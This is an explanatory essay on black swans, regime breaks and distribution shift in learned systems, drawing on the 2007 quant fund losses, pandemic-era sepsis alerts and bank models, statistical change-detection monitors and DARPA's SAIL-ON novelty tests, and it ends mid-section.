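# Black swans and regime breaks in AI systems: what they are, examples, and whether they can be anticipated

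## What counts as a black swan or a regime break

A black swan is a rare event with large consequences that the people affected had thought impossible or had not considered. A regime break is a lasting change in the process that produces a system's inputs or outcomes, so that records from before the change no longer describe what comes after it. Both ideas developed in finance and statistics. They matter for artificial intelligence because nearly every modern AI system learns from past data, which contain no examples of events that have never happened and don't show when an existing pattern will end.

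The phrase "black swan" goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who compared something extremely rare to one. Europeans later used the phrase for anything impossible, until Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, gave the phrase its present meaning in his book *The Black Swan* (2007).

### Whose surprise?

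Taleb defines a black swan by three conditions: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it; its impact is extreme; and after it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. Because of the third condition, a claim that someone could have seen the event coming is weak unless the evidence dates from before the event.

Whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer. Taleb's standard illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning for 1,000 days. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives the turkey a 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, chance of being fed again. This estimate rises every day and is highest on the morning the butcher arrives, but the butcher has known the date for months. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*,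 Taleb (2020) calls the event a black swan for the turkey and a white one for the butcher. He also argues that an objective probability model of black swans would defeat the purpose of the term, which describes somebody's incomplete knowledge.

Calling an AI failure a black swan requires saying whom it surprised. A deployed system's failure could surprise its developers, the company that operates it, its users, regulators, or outside researchers. It can surprise the operator even if researchers published an account of the weakness years earlier.

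The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from long records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations that offer no sound basis for a number. Uncertainty can itself be of two kinds. In the first, people know all the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, like a gambler drawing from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. In the second, they don't know all the possible outcomes, as when the urn also contains something the gambler hadn't considered. Most events called black swans are of the second kind, at least for the people facing them.

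### How a learned system depends on the past

A learned system begins as a general formula with a great many adjustable numbers. To predict repayment, for example, a lender's developers collect past loans, each pairing an input x (the applicant's income, debts and age) with an outcome y (whether the applicant repaid). A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible on average. The developers then measure the error on loans they held back from training. If the held-back loans and all future loans come at random from the same source, this error is a fair estimate of the average error on future loans, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of held-back loans grows.

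That guarantee concerns averages, so it offers little assurance about rare disasters. If a ruinous kind of case occurs once in 10,000 loans, a test on 1,000 loans has a 90% chance of missing it. The guarantee also no longer holds if the source changes.

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Its two main forms follow from a piece of elementary probability. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as

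P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) describes which inputs turn up and P(y | x) describes how outcomes depend on them. Either factor can move.

If P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays put, statisticians speak of covariate shift. The lender starts advertising at universities and receives applications from 19-year-olds. Any given 19-year-old is as likely to repay as before, but the training data held few of them, and in that region the formula is extrapolating. If P(y | x) changes, the usual term is concept drift. The town's largest employer closes, and applicants who look the same on paper now default more often. The difference matters a good deal for detection. A lender can spot the wave of students from the application forms alone, on the first day. It cannot see the second change in the forms at all and has to wait for missed payments, by which time it has made many more loans. (An out-of-distribution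 input is something narrower, a single case unlike anything the training data would produce, such as an applicant aged 140.)

A regime break is a lasting shift. The change in shopping habits each December is not one, because it reverses in January. A regime break and a temporary disturbance can look identical at first, so operators may retrain a system on a pattern that soon disappears, or wait for a lasting change to pass while using a model that no longer fits.

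Black swans and regime breaks can occur separately. Suppose a river's behaviour has not changed for thousands of years, and it produces a huge flood once in 500 years on average. A town with 60 years of records has an 89% chance of having no such flood on file. It builds its levee to the highest recorded mark and treats anything above that as impossible. If the flood then comes, the town has suffered a black swan, even though the river's behaviour has not changed. Taleb also uses levees to criticise naive reliance on records, pointing out that the record flood was higher than every flood before it, so a planner who had used the same method earlier would have missed it too. Formal work on black swans defines them within a stationary environment, where probabilities and rewards never change.

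A regime break can happen without surprising or ruining anyone. For example, a bakery forecasts its morning sales from the weather and the day of the week. The railway company announces a year ahead that it will permanently close the station opposite. When the station closes, sales drop by a fifth and stay there, and the forecasts run too high every morning until the owner retrains the model.

### Fat tails and the week of 6 August 2007

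How surprising an extreme event should be depends on the tails of the probability distribution, the parts far from its centre. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, values become rarer at an accelerating rate as they get further from the centre. Extremes remain far more common in a fat-tailed distribution. Taleb illustrates the difference with two people chosen at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, the likeliest split is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the likeliest split gives nearly all of it to one of them. The splits differ because wealth, unlike height, has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a huge total usually comes mostly from a single huge value.

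In a famous case from finance, people confused the two. Quantitative equity funds use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that market-wide movements cancel out. In August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value in about two weeks, most of it over three days. The S&P 500 index of American shares rose on the first two of those days.

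Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same family that each day bought the previous day's relative losers and bet against the relative winners. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, a total of 6.85%. Given its 2006 daily standard deviation of 0.52%, that is a loss of 7.6 standard deviations over three days. It gained 5.92% on 10 August and ended the week down 0.43%, which is not unusual.

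Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to a forced sale. In their account, a large fund or trading desk sold its share portfolio quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgage credit. Other funds had built similar portfolios by similar methods, so the sale pushed prices against them too. They cut their own positions, which pushed prices further. To show that the quality of the models hardly mattered, Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that all buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against shares with even ones. If one of these funds liquidates, the rest lose money. Borrowing made the real losses worse. The test strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and a fund that wanted to match its 1998 returns would have needed to raise its leverage from 2:1 to about 9:1.

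They stress that the inference is indirect. A second *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) later used transactions data and supported the main outline. It dated a brief liquidation to the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August, and found that traders who normally steady prices had withdrawn their capital starting on 8 August.

David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, whose own flagship quantitative fund was among the casualties, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out what that would mean if daily losses followed a bell curve. For a large number k of standard deviations, the chance of a loss at least that big is close to

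e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)).

The chance falls very quickly as k grows because k is squared in the exponent. At k = 25 it is about 3 in 10^138 on any given day, or one day in 1.3 × 10^135 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

For comparison, take a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails that Taleb and many others use as a convenient stand-in for market data. The choice of 3 is not arbitrary. The physicist and risk researcher Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, shows daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000 whose tails thin out at just this rate. If one rescales the curve so that its variance equals that of the bell curve, the chance of a loss of at least k standard deviations is

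(1/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)],

which for large k is close to 2/(3πk³). Doubling the size of the loss now divides its chance by eight, whatever the starting point. At k = 25 the result is about 1 in 74,000 trading days, or some 295 years.

| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected wait under a bell curve | Expected wait under the Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
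| 7 | 3.1 billion years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 295 years |

The bell-curve column comes from Dowd and colleagues, who assume 250 trading days a year. In a footnote, they dismiss the objection that real losses have fat tails, writing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. They seem to be wrong, because an ordinary fat-tailed curve moves it more than 130 places. That changes the loss from practically impossible to something that a bank founded in 1869 might expect once in a few lifetimes.

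A remark like Viniar's is therefore evidence against the model that produced the number 25. Taleb calls this Wittgenstein's ruler: someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than about the table. The 25-sigma loss is about 4 × 10^132 times likelier under the fat-tailed Student t than under the bell curve, so even a banker who had given the Student t one chance in a billion beforehand should have abandoned the bell curve after the loss. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk (2025)* still fits a bell curve to Dow Jones returns from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic crash, and gives odds of once in 2.74 × 10^14 years when discussing that crash.

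Fat tails do not explain the second half of the remark, though. If each day were independent of the last, two 25-sigma losses in a row would take about 22 million years to occur even under the Student t distribution, so something besides the shape of the curve had to be wrong. Khandani and Lo call it "disingenuous" to blame 25-standard-deviation events, and conclude that either the tails are extraordinarily fat or the standard deviation itself jumps from time to time. If it rises tenfold for a week, a loss of 25 old standard deviations is a loss of 2.5 new ones, which has a 0.6% chance of happening each day under a normal distribution. A forced sale that lasts several days also pushes prices the same way each day, so the losses are no longer independent. The funds had modeled volatility as a property of the market, but part of it came from their own crowded positions.

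The evidence suggests that the crash was mostly not a regime break. Khandani and Lo judge that the economic basis of these strategies had survived, and the simulated returns began rising again after the dip. The slow crowding of the previous decade looks more like a regime change, and hardly anyone outside the funds had a measure of it.

### Grey swans, dragon kings and the case for prediction

A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people know is possible but give little weight. Taleb points out that an extreme loss can be a grey swan to an analyst who uses fat-tailed distributions and a black swan to one who uses only thin-tailed ones. He also explains that fat tails make large shocks rare but enormous, though people often take them to mean frequent upheaval. Under a bell curve, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average, while under the Student t distribution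 described above, 82% do. Most days are therefore calmer than under a bell curve, so a long quiet stretch is poor evidence of thin tails.

Because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such events, Taleb advises people to measure and reduce their fragility, meaning how badly a large shock would hurt them. Fragility is easier to measure than the chance of a shock.

Sornette argues that some extreme events may be partly predictable. Many quantities, including earthquake energies and forest fire damage, follow a power law, a fat-tailed pattern in which each doubling of size reduces the frequency by a constant factor. On the standard view, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one but keeps growing, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette argues that in a number of systems, the very largest events are larger than even the power law would predict, because a separate mechanism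 amplified them. He calls these events dragon kings. If the mechanism takes time to build up, it may leave traces that make the event partly predictable.

In his market example, a one-day fall of 10% on the Nasdaq happens about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. Three in a row would be expected about once in 4 million years if the falls were independent, yet crashes of that size have occurred within living memory. He therefore counts whole runs of losses instead of single days. In 20 years of Nasdaq data, about 99% of the runs fit one smooth curve, and a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the rest belong to the same curve at the 99.9% level. Across markets, two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed bubbles. His best engineering example is the carbon-composite pressure tanks in rockets. As the load on a tank rises, small cracks give off sound and the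 rate of cracking accelerates in a characteristic way. The European aerospace industry routinely uses this pattern to judge when a tank would burst.

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, writes of the "myth of black swans" in finance. He lists general warning signs of an approaching change of regime: the system recovers more slowly from small shocks, its parts move more closely together, and its fluctuations grow. He says these signs show that a transition is coming, but not when. He compares the forecaster to a doctor who recognises that a patient is at risk.

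Just after describing these signs as universal, he reports that the great crashes often followed decreasing or stable volatility, which hardly fits with growing fluctuations. He cites his group's advance warnings of the American housing peak of 2006 and of falls in Chinese shares, but a list of successes without the false alarms can't establish how often such warnings are right. Pressure tanks are also easier to study than financial systems, because engineers can burst many tanks under the same load with microphones attached. AI systems probably resemble pressure tanks for some failures and financial systems for others, since developers can rerun some tests millions of times but meet other conditions only in deployment.

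### Kinds, instances and four questions

Part of the disagreement between Taleb and Sornette goes away when we distinguish forecasting a kind of failure from forecasting a particular instance of it, with its time, place and form. Seismologists can predict that a large earthquake will strike California, but not in which year. Khandani and Lo note that before August 2007, some academics had warned that hedge funds posed a growing risk to the financial system, but none had produced a timely forecast of when or how a shock might come. The shock that month surprised the industry. People who say afterwards that "everyone knew" usually mean the kind of failure, while those who say "nobody could have known" usually mean the instance, so both can be right about the same event.

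Foreseeing the kind of event is still useful. It is enough to justify building a higher levee or borrowing less, though not enough to know when to evacuate.

Four questions allow a comparison between failures as different as a market crash and a robot car stalled at a junction:

1. Had anyone described this kind of failure beforehand?
2. Could anyone have estimated its probability?
3. Did a usable signal precede the harm?
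4. What limited the damage?

The events of August 2007 had a rough precedent. In 1998 the fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed through a similar spiral of forced selling, but that spiral was in bonds, and the simulated share strategy showed no strain at the time.

A record with no extreme event in it cannot by itself show how likely one is, and a record with only one is hardly better. In about 55 years of S&P 500 returns, Taleb found that a single observation accounted for some 80% of the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are. Under a bell curve, its share would have been below 1%. Using a Student t distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate is sensitive to the degrees of freedom. Raising them from 3 to 4 lengthens the expected wait for a 25-sigma day from 295 years to about 2,100.

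There were warning signs before the large liquidation. Returns had shrunk year after year, leverage had presumably risen to compensate, the returns of different kinds of hedge fund had begun to move together, and a brief liquidation had occurred five days earlier, on 1 August. But it is doubtful that these signs were usable, because researchers assembled them only afterwards and no fund could see beforehand how many others held the same positions.

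Khandani and Lo suspect that the shares rebounded within days because they traded on open exchanges where everyone could see the prices. They think the losses would have been larger and the recovery slower with contracts that seldom trade. Many of the funds had rules for cutting positions after a loss. Such rules are sensible for one fund acting alone, but when many funds followed them in the same three days, their selling deepened the losses. Funds that had sold by the 9th also missed part of the recovery on the 10th.

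## The 2020 pandemic and models trained on earlier data

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital, who had a job and who could repay a loan within about a month. The market disturbance behind the fund losses of August 2007 had mostly reversed within a week, but these changes lasted much longer. Models in use when the pandemic began had been trained on earlier data. The effects on hospital alerts and banks' models are among the better documented.

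### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Many American hospitals run software that uses electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were far too many.

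Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the data matched the nurses' impression and whether other hospitals had the same experience. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They applied the same alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case.

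| Start of week, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left fewer healthy patients in the count. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The drop in patient numbers therefore explains at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, and the rest came from additional alerts.

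Those additional alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, and a model of severe illness should alert more often when patients are sicker. In that case, only the inputs had changed. Alternatively, the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was decent evidence of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often caused by a virus.

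Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Michigan case both as a change in the model's inputs and as a change in how those inputs related to sepsis. They attribute "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, but also write that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they were well placed to judge. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their figures show that there were more alerts, but not that the extra alerts were false. They also note that hospitals had designed their responses to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could start the wrong treatment routine. Both the inputs and the relationship had probably changed, but nobody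 can tell from alert counts how much each contributed.

### Banks' models in the same year

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the results of a Bank of England survey from August 2020. Answers came from 26 banks, 17 of them British, with about 88% of all UK bank assets between them. Nine banks, or about 35%, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. They could answer only on a scale from a large negative effect to a large positive one, so the survey doesn't show how far accuracy fell or what it cost. Half the banks nonetheless said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important.

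Bholat and colleagues attribute the damage to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower postpone payments. They write that the crisis changed both the data and the relations, but they don't say how much of the damage came from each. That depends on which inputs each model used. A wave of redundancies changed the inputs to a credit model that included employment status, but for a model that left it out, the redundancies changed the relation between the inputs and missed payments. Forbearance instead changes the record of the outcome. A borrower who can't pay but has permission to postpone isn't recorded as missing a payment, so a lender that retrained its model on those records could conclude that its customers were safer than they were.

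The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) added that nobody could have forecast the downturn from economic data alone or from historical predictors. A virus caused the downturn, and no lender's data included a variable for one.

Smaller banks had also begun to buy more of their models from outside suppliers, and Bholat and colleagues warn that banks with the same supplier could go wrong at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition affects many units at once. The sepsis alerts look like an example, because four separate health systems ran one company's model and alerts rose across their hospitals in the same few weeks after the first case.

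### Whether the pandemic was a black swan

Taleb denied that the pandemic was a black swan. On 31 March 2020 he told Bloomberg Television that he was "irritated" when people applied his term to it. According to The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, he had not coined the term as "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He considered the pandemic a white swan because he, Bill Gates, the science journalist Laurie Garrett and others had warned of one.

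The economist John Kay (2020) made a similar distinction in *Coronavirus*. To Europeans, a black swan had been unimaginable, not merely improbable, so nobody would have thought to offer a bet on one at any odds. Pandemics, by contrast, had been on published lists of threats for years. In The Conversation in May 2020, McGillivray, who directs a Canadian institute for disaster research, argued that the label matters in practice because if people treat such an outbreak as astronomically rare, they will fail to prepare for the next one, and those who failed to prepare for this one will have an excuse.

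All three were talking about public health. Whether the pandemic was a black swan for people who ran sepsis or credit models is a separate question, and they had much less warning. Still, statisticians had written about distribution shift in general for over a decade, and one model had already failed in a pandemic. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's web searches, completely missed the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. As Finlayson and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, the model relied on seasonal patterns, which that outbreak did not follow.

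So this kind of failure was already on record, but few people seem to have described what a respiratory pandemic would do to sepsis alerts or loan models. For most operators, the pandemic was therefore a grey swan at best. Finlayson and colleagues include new diseases and other "black swan" events in a checklist for hospitals, but they published it in July 2021, more than a year into the pandemic.

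A century of records gives a rough frequency for pandemics, but nobody could have put a useful probability on how one would affect a given model. That effect depends on things the records don't contain, such as whether hospitals cancel surgery or governments let borrowers stop paying. Kay argues that nature may be fairly stationary, but that the impact of a pandemic depends at least as much on medical knowledge, which changes.

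It is also uncertain how far the sepsis case was a regime break in the strict sense. The share of patients with an alert levelled off at 23% in the last two weeks of the study, which is too short a period to show that the change was lasting.

### How change detection works

Michigan learned of the change from its nurses. Statistical methods for change detection can also find such a change in a data stream, and factories have used them for quality control since long before machine learning. These methods look for a pattern across many observations, each of which may be unremarkable, so the task differs from recognising one unfamiliar input.

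The standard procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set it out as follows. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of the observations in normal operation and f₁ their distribution after the change. Each new observation x contributes a piece of evidence,

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

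which is positive if x is likelier under the new distribution and negative if it is likelier under the old one. The operator keeps a running score W, which starts at zero, and updates it by

W(new) = max( 0, W(old) + ℓ(x) ).

Before the change, the evidence is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. After the change, the evidence is positive on average, so the score climbs. When the score reaches a threshold b, the operator raises an alarm. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would drive the score far below zero, and new evidence of a change would first have to cancel that deficit.

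In an example by Xie and colleagues, the observations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and after the 500th observation their average moves from 0 to 0.1. A person looking at the plotted data can't see any difference. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1 it would have been quicker, except that it would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112. (The delay of 60 was a lucky one. By a standard approximation, the average for this shift and threshold is nearer 200.)

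Every such procedure faces this trade between false alarms and delay. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden developed what *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, describes as the first minimax theory of the problem: fix the average time between false alarms, then make the worst-case average delay as short as possible. If G is the average number of observations between false alarms, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

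ln(G) / D,

where D is the average of ℓ(x) after the change, or in other words the information that each observation carries about which distribution produced it. The approximation improves as G grows, and CUSUM attains it.

If G = 10,000 and D = 0.05, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.05 = 9.21/0.05, or about 184 observations. For a bell curve whose average moves by d standard deviations, D equals d²/2, so D = 0.05 is a move of about a third of a standard deviation. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer (G = 1,000,000) raises the delay only to 276 observations, but halving the size of the move cuts D to a quarter and raises the delay to about 737.

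The formula gives a rough idea of what a monitor could have done for the hospitals. Treat each patient on each day as one observation, with or without an alert. For the rise from 9.38% to 20.55% three weeks after the first case,

D = 0.2055 ln(0.2055/0.0938) + 0.7945 ln(0.7945/0.9062) ≈ 0.057.

An average hospital in the study had 423 patients before the pandemic, so one false alarm in ten years means a G of about 1.5 million. The delay is then about 250 observations, less than a day's worth of patients. One week after the first case, however, the share had risen only to 10.6%, which gives a D of about 0.0008 and an average delay of nearly seven weeks. The following week the share was 15%, and the average delay would have been about three days.

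On that basis, an alarm could plausibly have come about 17 days after the first case, four to eleven days before Michigan paused its model. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operator knew the new alert rate in advance and that observations were independent. In practice, a patient who sets off an alert one day is likely to set off another the next. The hospital would also have learned from an alarm only that alerts had become more frequent, which the nurses would soon notice anyway.

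### Betting against the assumption of no change

CUSUM in this form requires the distribution of the data after the change, f₁, which nobody in January 2020 could have written down for a COVID-19 ward. An operator can instead test whether the data still come from the old distribution, without specifying the new one. But Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any ordinary test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it, for example every day, even when the model is perfectly stable.

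Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains them through gambling. The operator gives each observation a score, for instance the true outcome minus the model's prediction, then ranks the newest score among all those so far and writes its rank as a fraction p between 0 and 1. If the source of the data hasn't changed, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true for any data and any model, however good or bad.

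An imaginary gambler now bets that p is not spread evenly. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each observation, picks ε from −1, 0 and 1. The observation then multiplies the capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = 1, a p of 0.9 raises the capital by 40% and a p of 0.1 cuts it by 40%. As long as the data haven't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and no betting strategy makes money in expectation. The capital is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. If the data change, the ranks begin to bunch up, and the capital of a gambler who notices the pattern grows large. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if nothing has changed, the chance of the capital ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of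 raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring runs.

To test this, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of 1,000 white wines, then ran them on 1,000 other white wines followed by red ones. Over 1,000 repetitions with a small neural network, the median alarm came at the 55th red wine. With support vector regression, another standard method, it came at the 156th. When they ignored the ratings and scored each wine only by its chemical distance from the nearest wine in the training data, the alarm came at the 29th.

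The method's weakness is that a gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes loses almost all the capital. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million observations without a change was 10^−1720. If a change then occurred, the capital would have to grow by a factor of 10^1722 to set off the alarm. One remedy is to restart the betting continually, as CUSUM in effect does, but this limits only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever raising one.

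Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the starting capital among an endless series of gamblers. One gambler starts betting at each observation and holds cash until then, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. That gambler's share of the capital is tiny if the change comes late, but the extra delay in detection grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with this guarantee can avoid such a delay.

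They tested the method on photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. After 8,000 clean images, they switched to badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 clean images for reference, the method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, against 245 for the best comparable earlier method. This advantage depends on the change coming late. In simulations where it came at the very start, the methods performed about equally well.

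### Harmless changes and late outcomes

An alarm of this sort means that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, says that mistaking a harmless shift for a harmful one leads to false alarms, wasted work, and sometimes the deactivation of a working system.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate the cases, using sepsis as an example. If a hospital's patients become somewhat younger, a sepsis model should still work, because its training data included many young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, or a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the model's predictions become unreliable. WATCH runs two betting schemes side by side, one on the inputs alone and one on the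 prediction errors. When the inputs change, it reweights the old data to resemble the new patients and checks whether the errors still look normal for patients of that kind. If they do, it raises no alarm. An alarm from the errors alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, while an alarm from both suggests that the inputs are too unfamiliar for the reweighting to handle.

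Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending data with a harmless change in the inputs. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. When they instead changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change in three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracks the error rate directly, with the same cap on false alarms. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the advantage of WATCH is that it avoids needless alarms.

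*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) makes a similar separation for models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance. A model can be badly wrong about how many loans will end early and still be right about which ones are most likely to. Xu's method takes each month's total as given and tests only whether the model's scores still pick out the right loans as strongly as they should. On data from January 2016 to August 2025, a monitor of the totals crossed its alarm threshold in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. A monitor of how strongly the scores picked out the right loans never crossed its threshold.

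Those years include the pandemic, but the result is weak evidence that the relation survived it. Xu's relation monitor placed its first bet in January 2016 and could have lost its capital in the four years before the pandemic began. A different rule of Xu's, which starts afresh every month, signalled a weakening relation in the frozen model in April 2018.

WATCH and Xu's method both need true outcomes, which often come late. In medicine, outcomes can also be expensive to establish or unavailable, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues note in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). Their monitor, which doesn't need outcomes, generates many plausible variants of the model and raises an alarm when one disagrees with the original unusually often on new cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses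 cases where outcomes arrive only occasionally. It fills the gaps with predicted outcomes, and in tests on images it detected harm sooner than a method that waited for the true ones. But a monitor that uses only inputs still misses a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. If fevers had been no more common in April 2020 but had a different cause, patients' temperatures would not have shown the change.

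Even a perfect monitor can start gathering evidence of a change only after it has happened. Detecting the change then takes a number of observations, so the delay depends on how fast they arrive. Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations take two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second. A hospital with hundreds of patients is near the fast end of that range, while a lender with monthly repayment records is near the slow end.

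Staff at Michigan limited the damage. Nurses complained, and an existing committee had the authority to switch the model off. Doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis without it. Switching it off also ended whatever correct warnings it was giving, and because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, it is hard to say how much the hospital lost.

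## DARPA's tests of systems on unannounced novelties

The pandemic happened to test models that hospitals and banks were already using. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, organised similar tests deliberately in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. Evaluators changed an AI system's environment partway through a test without warning the system or its developers.

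### How SAIL-ON staged its surprises

In *Introduction to open-world AI* (2025), Holder, Langley and colleagues call a world open if sudden, unannounced changes can degrade a system's performance because the designers didn't anticipate them or the training data didn't cover them. The system has to recover on its own, with little time and few examples. DARPA's call for proposals, as summarised in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), described novelty as a violation of stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world, so whether something is novel, like whether it is a black swan, depends on the observer.

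Researchers often design the tests for their own systems, so they know in advance what the novelties will be. To avoid this, DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six others to evaluate them, and put a firewall between the two groups. It also required each agent to work in several domains, so that nobody could tune a system to one game. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, a game in the style of Angry Birds, and image recognition.

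The evaluators sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. An opponent might adopt a new opening, or the rooks and bishops might swap starting squares. More drastically, all the pieces might move forward one square every three turns.

Each trial was a series of instances, such as 100 games of Monopoly. It began under normal conditions, and then the evaluators introduced one novelty, at a point the agent didn't know, and kept it until the end. Each trial was therefore a small-scale regime break. A conventional agent with no means of handling novelty served as the baseline and went through the same series.

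A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported a novelty after the change and not before it. The evaluators also recorded how many instances passed before detection and in what share of trials the agent raised a false alarm. They measured recovery mainly by

novelty reaction performance = (agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before it).

If the baseline won 50% of its games before the change and the agent wins 40% after it, the score is 0.8. This ratio can hide a strong agent's decline, since an agent that falls from 80% to 50% scores 1.0 against the same baseline. A second measure compares the agent and the baseline after the change. It divides the agent's performance by the sum of both performances, so 0.5 means that the two did equally well.

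### Results in Monopoly and Angry Birds

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the most successful Monopoly agents. The agent looks only one move ahead and scores the resulting position with a formula whose inputs include rents, prices and the chance of landing on each square. Throughout the game, it compares these inputs with their expected values. When one changes, it reports a novelty and uses the new value in the formula. For the dice, it keeps a running estimate of how often each number comes up.

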